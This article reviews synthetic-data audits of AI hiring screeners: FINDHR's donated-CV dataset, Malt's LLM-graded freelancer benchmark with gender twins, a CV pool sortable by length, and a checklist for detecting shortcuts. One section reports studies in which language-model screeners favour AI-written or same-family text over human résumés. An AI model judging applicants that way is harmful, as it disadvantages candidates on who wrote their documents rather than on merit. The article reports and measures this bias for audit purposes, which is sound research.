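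The privacy rule may have strengthened these correlations. If 30 women and 15 men donated CVs for the same sector and level of experience, the generator would produce only women's CVs for that combination. A gap caused by mixing sectors could also be much smaller for an employer filling one vacancy, because most of its applicants come from one sector.

The sample is also small, with only 270 CVs that specify a gender, about 135 for each. If half of these were qualified and Loos tested the models on all of them, the standard error of each gap would be about 8 points. If Loos tested on a fifth of them and trained on the rest, it would be about 19 points, and the smallest of the three gaps could easily be due to chance. Loos also found that the fairness measures changed with the demographic make-up of the pool while accuracy stayed stable, which is another reason not to expect gaps of the same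 size elsewhere.

### What the privacy rule cost

The requirement of 20 real CVs applies to each combination of sector, experience and demographic attribute. The donation form had 21 sectors and the dataset has four bands of experience, so the 948 usable CVs average only 11 per combination before anyone specifies a demographic attribute. The smaller the group, the more CVs a combination needs. If each group is spread evenly across sectors and levels of experience, the requirements are roughly these:

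| Group | Share of donors | CVs needed in one sector and experience band |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 51% | 40 |
| Ethnic minority | 20% | 100 |
| LGBTQ+ | 17% | 120 |
| Ethnic-minority women (if half the minority are women) | 10% | 200 |
| Disabled | 7% | 270 |
| Muslim | 3% | 590 |

In practice, every CV in the dataset specifies just one demographic attribute, because no combination of two had enough donors. An auditor therefore can't use the dataset to test for intersectional discrimination, such as a screener treating minority women worse than both minority men and other women.

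The dataset has no disabled applicants and no Muslims, Jews, Hindus or Buddhists. Every CV that specifies a religion is for a Christian, which is odd because donors with no religion outnumbered Christians by 491 to 420. About 440 of the 1,730 CVs seem to have been generated according to religion or disability, and they can't be used to compare groups because the dataset has no other group to compare them with.

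Some groups that did pass are tiny. Of the 242 CVs that specify LGBTQ+ status, about 15 (6%) describe LGBTQ+ applicants. A selection rate based on 15 applicants has a standard error of up to 13 percentage points. Generating more CVs for this group would add little, because they would all come from the same few donors.

Only six sectors remain, none of them manual, and business and clerical jobs make up over half of the CVs. The donation form let people in jobs that don't use CVs type in their work history instead, and about 7% of donors sent no document. But the generator skipped these entries.

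Gatzioura acknowledges that synthetic data can't be representative if the original data isn't. *Designing a responsible AI assisted hiring pipeline* (Maddii, 2025) reports that, at FINDHR's closing conference, Gatzioura recommended synthetic CVs for testing a system before launch and stressed the role of real data in monitoring it afterwards. EU law also favours synthetic data for detecting bias where such data is adequate, but this dataset isn't adequate for detecting bias against disabled applicants.

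The researchers plan to write 100 CVs by hand for each of three missing sectors: education, tourism, and arts and crafts. These would rest on the researchers' idea of a typical CV, which the donations were meant to replace. Lowering the threshold from 20 to five would cut the number of CVs needed for disabled applicants from about 270 to 70 per combination, at some risk to donors. Another option is to drop the sector requirement for small groups. Together, the 84 disabled donors are well over the threshold of 20, but an auditor could then test only how a screener treats disabled applicants in general, not within each sector.

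## Freelancer profiles graded by a language model

The FINDHR researchers had fewer than a thousand usable CVs, and the ones they generated had no merit label. Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, had far more data, and its researchers used a language model to supply the labels. Warren Jouanneau and three colleagues published the resulting benchmark in November 2026 as *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*. It tests whether search software finds suitable freelancers for a project, and whether the software ranks a freelancer differently when the profile uses feminine rather than masculine word forms.

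### From real profiles to invented ones

The researchers started with 660,000 anonymised profiles and 124,000 project records. Software grouped job titles with similar spellings, and people merged the groups into 134 occupations. The researchers extracted the skills typical of each occupation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, added typical tasks and example projects for four levels of experience. Giving the generator only these summaries protects the real freelancers' privacy but discards the way they write.

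To create a profile, the program draws one to three occupations and a persona, which sets traits including experience, career aims and tone. It then draws four to nine past projects that match the persona. A freelancer with intermediate experience gets one to three entry-level projects and three to six intermediate ones. If the persona values stability, 70% of the projects last more than six months. Gemini 2.5 Pro turns these details into text, with deliberate typos in some profiles.

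The model writes clients' project briefs in the same way as the freelancer profiles and from the same lists of tasks. This probably makes matching too easy, because a brief and a suitable profile tend to describe the work in similar terms. A real client who wants a website may not know the names of the tools that the right freelancer lists.

The finished dataset has 4,019 profiles, 200 briefs and 200 short search queries. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a newer and lighter model, graded every profile against every brief and query, from −2 (severe mismatch) to 3 (optimal match), and gave a reason for each of the 1,607,600 grades. An auditor can use the grades to compare any two applicants, which isn't possible with Castleman and colleagues' axioms.

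The grading method comes from Jouanneau, Jouffroy and Palyart (2026, *An Efficient Long-Context Ranking Architecture With Calibrated LLM Distillation*). They described each step of the scale in words, such as "Can perform with some ramp-up", and showed the model twelve profiles at a time, including at least one perfect match and one unsuitable one. The benchmark instead uses random batches of ten. If the occupations are equally common and the average profile has two occupations, only about 60 of the 4,019 profiles share a given brief's occupation, and about 86% of random batches contain none of them, so the grader would usually have no good match for comparison. This could matter because Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*) cite evidence that the documents early in a batch influence a model's grades for later ones. Random order should at least turn most of this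 effect into noise rather than bias.

### Checking the grades

Three members of the research team independently graded 80 pairs of briefs and profiles, using the same guidelines as the model. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which treats a large disagreement as worse than a small one:

κ = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the average squared difference between two raters' grades, and *D*ₑ is what it would be if their grades were paired at random. If *D*ₒ is 0.8 and *D*ₑ is 3.2, kappa is 0.75.

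| | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | – | 0.856 | 0.679 |
| Annotator B | 0.856 | – | 0.676 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.814 | 0.860 | 0.687 |

Kappa averaged 0.737 between pairs of human annotators and 0.787 between the model and each human. The higher average doesn't show that the model is a better judge, because annotator C, who agreed least with the other annotators and the model, is in two of the three human pairs but only one of the three pairs with the model. Without C, kappa is 0.856 between the two remaining humans and averages 0.837 between the model and each of them. The model agrees with each annotator about as well as the other annotators do.

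The pairs in this check are not typical of the dataset, however. The published agreement figures imply that each rater considered between a quarter and three-quarters of the 80 pairs relevant, meaning a grade of 1 or more. The share must be far lower in the full dataset, since most freelancers work in a different occupation from the one a brief asks for. Suppose 60 profiles suit a brief and the grader finds them all, but it also wrongly accepts 2% of the other 3,959. It will then mark 139 profiles as relevant, 79 of them wrongly. A check on 80 pairs could easily miss a 2% error rate. The annotators also graded no pairs with short queries, which account for half of the labels.

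A grade is an opinion about a finished text, so even perfect agreement between the model and the human annotators would not make these labels true by construction, as Castleman and colleagues' are. Agreement is evidence that a grade is right, but people and models can make the same mistake, such as overrating a profile that repeats words from the brief. The annotators were also members of the team that built the test, rather than clients choosing a freelancer to pay.

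One way to look for shared mistakes is to compare reasons as well as grades. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) did something similar in *LLMs as Assessors*. They asked models to highlight the passages that made a Wikipedia article relevant, as human assessors had already done, and concluded that models can reduce the assessors' work but not replace them. Malt's grader already gives a reason for each grade, so the annotators could check the reasons too.

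An earlier comparison with real decisions was less encouraging. Jouanneau and colleagues ran their grading method with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, on Malt's historical records. The grader accepted 91% of the freelancers listed as suitable, but also 71% of those listed as unsuitable. Malt's researchers consider these records noisy and biased, and the freelancers listed as unsuitable may have been close to suitable. The newer grader may well do better, but the researchers don't report comparing it with real decisions.

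### When related models write and grade

Gemini models wrote and graded the profiles. Language models sometimes give higher grades to text from their own family, but one model wrote every profile here, so this bias would probably raise all the grades by similar amounts. A shared error about the work would do more harm. If both models wrongly treat a certain tool as necessary for data engineers, the suitable profiles will list it and the grader will give them higher grades for it. The labels will then look consistent even though they don't match what clients want.

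Search software trained on Gemini's output could also have an unfair advantage. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that model judges favoured chatbots trained on text from the judge itself. The paper's measure of this bias averaged 23.6% in one comparison, but only 2.8% when the text came from a different series in the judge's family. Malt's writer and grader are from different series, so the effect may be small, although the experiment involved chat answers rather than grades for freelancers.

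Research on web search gives mixed evidence on whether model grades at least put search systems in the right order. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, estimated that using GPT-4's grades instead of human ones raised nDCG by about 0.2, but the order of the systems mostly held. Balog and colleagues found that the order reversed when they compared a ranking built directly from human assessors' grades with one produced by Gemini 1.5 Flash. Under the human grades, the first ranking scored 0.892 and the Flash ranking 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the first scored 0.864 and the Flash ranking 0.947. All these models are now old, but the result is a reason to test some of Malt's rankings against human grades too.

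The grader could also be biased against a group. Malt's researchers cite their own audit of Gemini 2.0 Flash as reassurance. That audit, *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* by Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, found almost no average effect of female or Arabic names on scores for software developers. But the model scored women lower for writing jobs, and names mattered more when it ranked three profiles together, which is closer to grading in batches of ten.

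### Gender twins in five languages

For the fairness test, the researchers took 669 profiles in English, French, Spanish, German and Dutch, almost exactly one for each occupation in each language. Gemini 2.5 Flash made a twin of each by switching the gender of pronouns, adjectives and job titles while keeping the skills and experience the same. One researcher, a specialist in algorithmic fairness, reviewed all the twins. Each pair has a planted label of equal merit, so the test doesn't depend on the grades, and any difference in rank comes from the wording.

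How much a profile's wording changes with the writer's gender depends on the language. García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages*, distinguish languages like Spanish and German, in which every noun has a gender, from languages like English, which mark gender mostly in pronouns. A man and a woman can both write "I am an experienced consultant" in English, but in French "un consultant expérimenté" becomes "une consultante expérimentée" when the writer is a woman. Similar changes occur throughout the profile, so a French profile can reveal the writer's gender without a name.

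The researchers tested 11 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can find the profiles closest to a brief. They placed each version of a twin among the other 4,018 profiles and compared the versions' ranks. The "overlap" in the table below is the share of cases in which both versions reached the top ten, out of those in which at least one did.

"Direction" runs from −1, when every change favours the masculine version, to +1, when every change favours the feminine one. To calculate it, the researchers order the changes from smallest to largest and weight them 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the feminine version loses 100 places in one case, 20 in another and gains 5 in a third, the weights are 3, 2 and 1, and the score is (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67.

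These are some of the results for briefs. Each cell in the last three columns gives French, Spanish and German in that order.

| Model | nDCG, top ten | Overlap | Direction | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Embed v2 (large) | 0.72 | 0.74, 0.53, 0.73 | −0.04, 0.12, −0.10 | 114, 121, 113 |
| Qwen3 | 0.65 | 0.83, 0.80, 0.72 | −0.22, −0.21, −0.46 | 106, 80, 123 |
| PPLX Embed | 0.65 | 0.54, 0.46, 0.73 | −0.24, −0.11, −0.03 | 122, 109, 97 |
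| Nomic Embed v2 | 0.60 | 0.42, 0.44, 0.74 | −0.82, −0.78, −0.70 | 198, 205, 168 |
| BGE-m3 | 0.53 | 0.59, 0.64, 0.61 | −0.36, −0.29, −0.53 | 152, 163, 176 |
| E5 (large) | 0.53 | 0.14, 0.41, 0.50 | −0.96, −0.90, −0.87 | 431, 341, 296 |
| E5 (base) | 0.47 | 0.20, 0.41, 0.25 | −0.99, −0.98, −0.97 | 525, 471, 442 |

Arctic Embed v2 ranked freelancers best, ahead of Qwen3 and PPLX Embed, which beat it by six or seven points on a general test of embedding models. The nDCG here assigns a weight of 7 to an optimal match, 3 to a grade of 2 and 1 to a grade of 1. Lower grades get zero, so ranking a severe mismatch above a mild one does not reduce a model's score.

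The E5 models strongly favoured masculine forms. Arctic Embed v2 showed little preference for either gender, but its rankings still depended heavily on the wording. In Spanish, when one version of a freelancer's profile reached the top ten, the other missed it 47% of the time. Gains and losses for women roughly cancelled out, but an individual woman could still drop out of the top ten.

Most of the changes in rank happened far down the list, where no recruiter would look. The overlap figures are more relevant to hiring, but they may be based on few cases. The 200 briefs have 2,000 top-ten places in total, and the original profiles for one language's twins would fill only about 67 of these if they ranked as well as the other profiles.

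The masculine advantage may also depend on how the briefs are worded. If French briefs ask for a "développeur", the masculine form, a profile that uses the same word will match more closely. The researchers don't report which forms the briefs use, but rewriting the briefs in the feminine would test this explanation. The type of search also matters, since Qwen3 favoured masculine forms in French and Spanish when given briefs but feminine forms when given short queries.

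García-Sardiña and colleagues independently tested job titles and also found that gender affected rankings. They used an E5 model to search for jobs similar to "lawyer" in Spanish. Two of the top 20 results for "abogado" (masculine) were titles such as associate or assistant, compared with eight for "abogada" (feminine). They chose this example because it had the largest difference for that model in Spanish.

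In English and Dutch, every model's average change was less than one place, and the overlap was always 1. These results are almost no evidence of fairness, because the English twins differ by a few pronouns at most and the Dutch ones may be nearly identical to their originals. A model that penalised women's names or career breaks would score just as well, because the test includes neither.

### Two comparisons with real data

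The researchers compared the invented profiles with an equally large sample of real ones from Malt's platform. The invented profiles were longer, averaging 142 words or word fragments against 114, but used 22,000 different words against 33,000. They also had fewer paragraphs, averaging 2.25 against 3.58. The occupation summaries contained only 24,000 different words, which limited what the generator could produce. The benchmark therefore tests search software on fewer synonyms, rare tools and odd phrasings than it would have to handle on the platform.

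The other comparison tests whether the synthetic data is useful for training. The researchers trained one copy of Arctic Embed v2 on the synthetic data and another on an equal amount of real data. They tested both copies and the original model on real interactions between clients and freelancers. In the table, precision is the share of the top ten freelancers who were suitable. Reciprocal rank is one divided by the position of the first suitable freelancer, averaged over searches.

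| Extra training | nDCG | Precision | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Synthetic data | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Real data | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Share of the real-data gain | 80% | 88% | 64% |

Synthetic training raised nDCG by 0.54 − 0.42 = 0.12 and real training raised it by 0.57 − 0.42 = 0.15, so synthetic training produced 80% of the gain from real training. Because the published scores are rounded, the true share could be from about 73% to 87%. This is good evidence that the invented profiles and grades contain information about which freelancers suit which projects.

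Scores on the synthetic benchmark don't necessarily carry over to real hiring. The untrained Arctic Embed v2 scored 0.72 on the synthetic briefs but only 0.42 on the real interactions. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the pools and labels differ, but an employer would probably see a score below 0.72 in practice.

### Useful for training, untested for bias

*Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs* (2017) named this kind of experiment *train on synthetic, test on real*. An audit is closer to the reverse, because it uses invented people to test a system built on real data. The 2017 paper describes the reverse test as less informative, since a system can do well on it even if the generator produces only a few kinds of example. An audit has the same weakness, because a screener may treat 4,019 tidy profiles fairly and still mishandle the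 unusual ones that the generator never produces.

An average can also hide differences between groups. If 10% of the suitable freelancers are women, a system that finds 72% of the suitable men and 52% of the suitable women finds 70% overall, the same as a system that finds 70% of each group. The two systems would look the same in Malt's training experiment.

It also doesn't show whether gender endings would have the same effect on real profiles. Real freelancers may write in fragments or use English job titles, so their profiles may contain fewer gender endings than the generated prose, which would make the effect smaller. But the effect could be larger on Malt because it has over 850,000 freelancers, about 200 times as many as the benchmark. Many more of them will have nearly identical scores, so a small drop in score would move a freelancer down more places.

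Jouanneau and colleagues compared real men and women for an earlier ranking model, and the share of suitable freelancers it found differed by at most one percentage point between the two groups. But the men and women were different people, whose profiles differ in more than grammar. Malt could measure the effect of grammar directly by making copies of real profiles with only the grammatical gender changed, running the same 11 models on the copies, and publishing only the changes in rank.

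Studies of synthetic tables, such as patient records, show that usefulness and bias don't always carry over together. In *An Analysis of the Deployment of Models* (2021), models trained on one generator's data generally performed better on real data than the synthetic tests had predicted, but were less fair than predicted in most experiments. *Downstream Fairness Caveats with Synthetic Healthcare Data* (2022) reports that synthetic health data failed to reproduce a racial bias in the original and introduced new ones. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) reports closer agreement, with fairness measures on real and synthetic data differing by less than 0.1 on average. If the measure is a difference in selection rates, though, 0.1 is ten percentage points, nearly five times the racial gap that Kline and colleagues found among large US employers.

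## A synthetic pool that could be sorted by document length

Malt's invented profiles were longer than real ones and used a smaller vocabulary. Such differences are more harmful when they correlate with the planted label, because a screener can then score well by relying on a surface feature, known as a shortcut, without judging anyone's merit.

Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) report in *Prioritize, Don't Decide* that a synthetic pool in a test of their own product could be sorted by document length. The product, the CV Priority Sorter, runs on AcademicTransfer, a Dutch national platform for academic jobs. It suggests an order in which a hiring committee should read CVs and leaves every decision to the committee. At first it ranks CVs by how closely their text matches the advert. Once a committee member has marked three CVs as relevant and three as irrelevant, it trains a small model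 on those labels and retrains it after each new label.

### Three hundred CVs for one job

The researchers had a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, write 300 CVs for a real assistant professorship in computer science. The advert had six requirements, covering the doctorate, publications, building systems, teaching, funding and communication. The prompt contained the advert, a standard layout and a rubric for four tiers, and the model wrote 75 CVs for each tier.

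| Tier | Requirements met | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All six | More than six, at least three of them in venues the advert names |
| 2 | About four | Three, one of them in a top venue |
| 3 | About one | One, not in a top venue |
| 4 | None | – |

A venue here is a conference or journal. The upper two tiers count as relevant, so half the pool is relevant.

The tool seemed to work very well. After training, it correctly classified 95.7% of the CVs as relevant or irrelevant. A committee following its order would need to read 49% of the pile to find 95% of the relevant CVs. It would need to read 63% if it used the tool's order from before the tool had any labels, and 95% if it read in an arbitrary order. The lowest possible figure is 47.5%, because half of the CVs were relevant and the committee must read 95% of that half.

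The researchers also ranked the CVs by number of characters. Bottom-tier CVs averaged 3,945 characters and top-tier ones 6,292. The shortest top-tier CV had 5,263 characters and the longest CV in any other tier had 5,243, so sorting by length put all 75 top-tier CVs first. This ranking had an nDCG of 0.994, compared with 0.9997 for the trained tool. Top-tier CVs were longer because a candidate with seven papers and some grants has more to list, even though nobody had asked for longer CVs.

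If the measure covers all 300 CVs and the tiers are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0, even a random order would score about 0.85. Sorting by character count still closes nearly all of the gap between that score and a perfect one.

Sorting by length was much worse at finding the last few relevant CVs, which were short. A committee reading the longest CVs first would have to read 64% of the pile to find 95% of the relevant ones. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore stopped reporting measures that focus on the top of the list and kept this percentage, which they call reading depth.

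### Why the diversity check missed it

The researchers had already checked that the language model wasn't writing the same CV over and over. They removed names, institutions, dates and lists of venues, then measured how many five-word phrases the CVs shared. The overlap was 10% to 21% for CVs in the same tier and at most 6% for CVs in different tiers.

This check can find near-copies, but it can't reveal a link between length and tier, because a long CV and a short one can both be original. Removing the venues also removed much of what distinguished the tiers. However, CVs shared more phrases within their own tier than across tiers, so the wording also depended on the label, which hinted that length might too.

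Language models leave such traces in other fields too. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) compared real patents with ones that models had written to fit given categories. About half of the real texts mentioned a category by name, while 79% to 91% of the generated ones did.

### The repair

For a second pool, Mohammadi and colleagues kept the advert and rubric but told the model to write 700 to 800 words for every CV, whatever its tier. About 90% of the CVs fell within the accepted range. The table shows how well several methods ranked each pool without committee labels. BM25 is a standard keyword-search formula, and the cross-encoder is a language model that reads the advert and the CV together.

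| Ranking method | Correlation with tier, first → second pool | Reading depth, first → second pool |
|---|---|---|
| Document length | 0.862 → 0.395 | 64% → 85% |
| Mentions of the advert's venues | 0.766 → 0.934 | 98% → 48% |
| BM25 | 0.805 → 0.670 | 72% → 79% |
| The tool's text matching | 0.634 → 0.510 | 65% → 72% |
| Cross-encoder | 0.937 → 0.912 | 56% → 48% |

The correlations are Spearman's, and with only four tiers the highest possible value is about 0.97. In the new pool, counting how often a CV names the advert's venues therefore separates the tiers almost perfectly. The researchers attribute this to the rubric defining merit partly by the number of papers in those venues, and to the fixed length concentrating that signal. They also had to switch to GPT-5 mini because the original model was no longer available, so some of the change may come from the new model.

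Longer CVs are still more likely to be relevant in the new pool, though the pattern is weaker than before. Of the 75 longest, 62 are relevant, compared with the 37 or 38 expected by chance.

### What survived

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that their main result holds. After 24 randomly chosen labels, the tool's reading depth on CVs it hadn't trained on was 48.2%, close to the best possible. This is good evidence that the tool doesn't need the large differences in length in the first pool, but much weaker evidence that it identifies good candidates, because counting venue names gives a reading depth of 47.7% with no labels.

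The tool's performance before labelling held up less well. Its correlation with the tiers fell from 0.63 to 0.51, so part of the earlier correlation probably came from document length. The researchers also no longer trust the first pool for comparing ways of representing text. On that pool, a simple classifier based on word frequencies assigned 95% of CVs to the right tier, while one based on the tool's own language model got 89% right.

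One finding doesn't depend on document length. It concerns the tool's agreement score, a weighted kappa that shows the committee how well the tool's four priority levels match their labels. In simulations, the score rose to 0.92 after 60 labels and then fell to 0.87 after 120, even though the tool ranked CVs as well as before. The score fell because the tool's predictions had become more confident, which pushed CVs across the fixed cutoffs between levels.

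### Half the pool was relevant

The share of relevant CVs also distorts the results. Finding 95% of the relevant CVs requires reading at least that many CVs, so the "half the pile" result mostly reflects the decision to make half the CVs relevant. Mohammadi and colleagues retested a trained model on samples in which only 10% were relevant. The committee then had to read 16% of the pile to find 95% of the relevant CVs. This was 1.63 times the optimum of 9.5%, up from 1.06 times the optimum when half the CVs were relevant.

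In a pile of 300, this means the committee reads about 47 CVs to find 28 or 29 relevant ones. About 61% of the CVs it reads are relevant, compared with 94% in the balanced pool.

Real use with only 10% relevant CVs would probably be harder still, because the researchers lowered the prevalence only after training the model. A committee labelling CVs at random would have to read about 30 to find the three relevant ones the tool needs before it can train, compared with about six in the balanced pool. The tool also gives its untrained score half the weight whenever fewer than 20% of labels belong to the rarer class, as would usually happen at 10%.

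Prevalence also affects a finding that changed the product. The tool had a button that suggested labelling the CV the model was least sure about. In simulations with 120 labels, the committee had to read 82% of the pile when it followed these suggestions, compared with 69% when it labelled CVs at random and 65% when it labelled none. Only 22 of the 120 suggested CVs were relevant. The committee needs 143 relevant CVs, so it would have to find another 121, and even with a perfect ranking it would read at least 241 of the 300.

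With 30 relevant CVs in the pile, the same mistake would add much less reading. The committee would need to find 29 of them, and labelling 120 CVs at random would turn up about 12, so it would have to read at least 137 CVs. If the button found no relevant CVs, that minimum would rise by only 12. In the balanced pool, the difference between the two methods was 38 CVs. The researchers were right to change the button, but the size of the harm they measured depends on their pool.

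### Do language models prefer their own writing?

A screener can also separate strong from weak candidates by who wrote their documents. If an auditor takes the strong candidates from one source and the weak ones from another, a screener that favours the first source's style will appear to select on merit.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested for such a preference using 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were widely used. For each résumé, a model wrote a new opening summary based on the rest of the text. The same model then compared the two summaries, shown in random order without the résumé or a job advert, and picked the one it judged stronger. The researchers told the models to stay within the length range of the middle half of the human summaries. The human summaries ran from 3 to 1,216 words, so the researchers also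 adjusted statistically for length and many other features of style.

After this adjustment, the larger models still chose their own summary far more often than the human one, by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the 82-point gap, which means it chose its own summary 91% of the time. The smallest model showed no preference for its own summary. In simulated hiring with four interview places for ten résumés, the version written by the screening model was 23% to 60% more likely to get a place, depending on the occupation. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

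This is strong evidence that those models preferred AI-written summaries to human ones, but not that they preferred their own to other models'. When Xu and colleagues had models compare their summaries with another model's, the adjusted preference for their own was 12 to 16 points for DeepSeek-V3 and close to zero for Llama 3.3 70B, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries. When they used human judgements of quality instead of the statistical adjustment, they found no significant self-preference between models. But that test was small, and one estimate could have been anywhere from −22 to +47 points.

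The researchers also tried to reduce the preference. Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text lowered the gap from 82 to 61 points. Adding two very small models and taking a majority vote lowered it to 30. Most of that second improvement may come from the small models voting at random, because two random votes would halve any preference the main model has, including its preference for better candidates.

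Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, found much smaller effects with newer models. They had 11 models write cover letters for real CVs, then had nine of those models score the applications from 1 to 10. When the screening model received both the CV and the letter, the largest bonus for its own letters was 0.22 points (DeepSeek V4 Flash), and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such bonus. The score gap between well-matched and moderately matched CVs was about ten times as large, at 2.25 points.

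Even these small bonuses partly reflect preferences that the screeners share. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored its own letters 0.14 points above its average, but the nine screeners together scored them 0.12 above. Pagan and colleagues found that measurable features, especially similarity to the job advert, explained almost as much of the remaining variation in scores as which model wrote the letter. The choice of model could still matter near a cutoff. In the worst combination, where strong candidates used a small free model and weaker ones used a better model, 1.8 of 25 strong candidates lost their place.

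As a safeguard, Castleman and colleagues used two models to write their résumés. They found that Claude and Gemini didn't necessarily do better on résumés they had written themselves. The same model wrote both résumés in each pair, so this finding is weak evidence about self-preference.

Studies outside hiring disagree about how far models favour their own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose story elements from a fixed list and then rate one another's choices, so that no model could recognise its own prose. Self-preference disappeared after they allowed for the quality of the choices and excluded two models that put more than 80% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. But describing a selection as "your own" instead of another model's raised its rating by about 0.4 points out of 7. *Are LLM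 Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that much apparent self-preference came from models being unsure which answer was right. Allowing for this removed almost all of it on mathematics problems, but 7 of 11 models still showed it on a general-knowledge test. In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model ranked its own answer higher than outside models did, even after accounting for the order of the answers and how generous each judge was.

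A model's preference for AI-written over human text can probably be large, while its preference for its own text over another model's probably is smaller and varies by model and task. An auditor can protect a test from both by having each writer produce the same share of strong and weak candidates and not telling the screener who wrote what.

### Shortcut or evidence of merit?

A simple feature can predict the label without being a flaw. To test whether models favour long résumés, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to lengthen and shorten real ones. A second model reviewed the resulting pairs and judged that only 10% differed in length without other important changes. The long versions had gained duties and achievements and the short ones had lost them, so a screener may be right to prefer the longer résumé in such a pair.

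A useful test of whether a feature is a shortcut is whether changing it alone would make the candidate better. Padding a CV with empty sentences doesn't, so length is a shortcut wherever it predicts the label independently of the content. Publishing another paper in a leading venue does make a candidate better under this rubric, so the number of such papers is evidence of merit. But a CV can also name a conference because the applicant once attended it, so counting how often the name appears is a shortcut.

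A test can be too easy even when screeners rely on real evidence of merit. In the invented pool, the rubric ties merit so closely to publication venues that a screener hardly needs to consider anything else. Strong applicants to a real computer science post might publish in venues the advert doesn't name, and a committee would weigh their papers against their teaching.

In pairs of Chen and Xiao's résumés, two keyword formulas picked the better candidate 49% and 48% of the time, no better than chance, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 78% of the time. A program that counted the rubric's exact phrases and the years of experience was right every time, but only because those counts define who is better. The model's score is therefore hard to explain by simple word matching, though it doesn't show that the model can weigh qualifications that no rubric lists.

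A shortcut such as document length inflates a screener's score only if the screener responds to it. In a hiring audit, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found almost no correlation between a résumé's length and its success, averaging −0.02 for direct comparisons and −0.11 for scores. But those résumés differed only slightly in length, whereas the top-tier CVs in the AcademicTransfer pool were on average 60% longer than the bottom-tier ones.

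### Checking a pool before using it

Mohammadi and colleagues recommend ranking any constructed pool by two or three simple features before trusting it. A fuller check could go as follows.

1. Count the characters and lines in each document, its keyword overlap with the advert, and anything the rubric counts, such as papers or years of experience. Record which model or person wrote it.
2. Rank the pool by each count, in both directions, and score these rankings with the same measures as the screener. With 300 documents, a Spearman correlation beyond about ±0.11 is unlikely to be chance. For pairs, count how often the better candidate has the longer résumé. Limiting the difference in length to 10% isn't enough, because a résumé that is always 2% longer still gives the answer away.
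3. Train a simple classifier on all the features together and test it on documents it hasn't seen. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) did this with six surface features on public tests of language models. The AUC was 0.973 on one test, where guessing gives 0.5, and 0.525 on another. On a third, word count alone reached 0.710, well below the six features together.
4. Where a feature is a shortcut, break its link with the label and repeat the whole check, since another feature may take its place. Giving every tier the same spread of lengths is better than giving every CV the same length, because real CVs vary.
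5. Write some CVs in which the feature and the label disagree, such as a padded CV for a weak candidate, a brief one for a strong candidate, and one that names a leading conference only as an event the applicant attended. Report the screener's results on these separately.
6. Publish the best simple ranking's score next to the screener's. If counting venue names does as well as the screener, the pool is too easy to show whether the screener can do anything more.

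## Training and testing on deliberately biased hiring labels

The tests described so far give applicants known merit and check whether a screener detects it. Some researchers also add a known bias to the labels. They start with labels they regard as correct, alter some of them in a known way, train a model on the altered labels and score it against the correct ones. This lets them test whether a fairness method corrects the bias they added. A fairness method is any change to the training data, the training process or the model's output intended to make the model treat groups alike. Ordinary hiring records can't support such a test, because the only labels an auditor could score against are already biased.

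### A model that copies past recruiters

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 are qualified. Past recruiters judged everyone correctly, except that they rejected 150 (30%) of B's qualified applicants. The records therefore show 500 qualified applicants in A and 350 in B.

The first of three models copies the recruiters' decisions exactly. The second accepts all the qualified applicants and no one else. The third copies the recruiters' decisions and then, to equalise the selection rates, accepts 150 more people at random from the 650 group B applicants the recruiters rejected. About 35 of those 150 will be qualified.

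| | Copies recruiters | Accepts exactly the qualified | Copies recruiters, adds 150 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the records | 100% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| False positive rate for B on the records | 0% | 23% | 23% |
| Selection rates, A and B | 50%, 35% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| True accuracy | 92.5% | 100% | 88.5% |
| Share of B's qualified applicants found | 70% | 100% | 77% |

An auditor who trusts the records will think the copying model is perfect, although it misses 30% of B's qualified applicants. The correct model will seem to favour B, because it accepts 150 of the 650 people recorded as unqualified.

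An auditor also can't tell the correct model from the one that adds people at random, because the two score the same on every measure that can be calculated from the records. Yet the random model makes about 231 mistakes, more than the recruiters' 150. Selection rates don't depend on labels, so an auditor can use them to detect the copying model here, but only because we know that the two groups are equally qualified.

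### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Researchers who test fairness methods on ordinary data usually find that fairer models are less accurate. In the example, replacing the copying model with the correct one lowers accuracy against the recorded labels by 7.5 points and raises accuracy against the true labels by the same amount, so the apparent loss of accuracy comes entirely from the bad labels.

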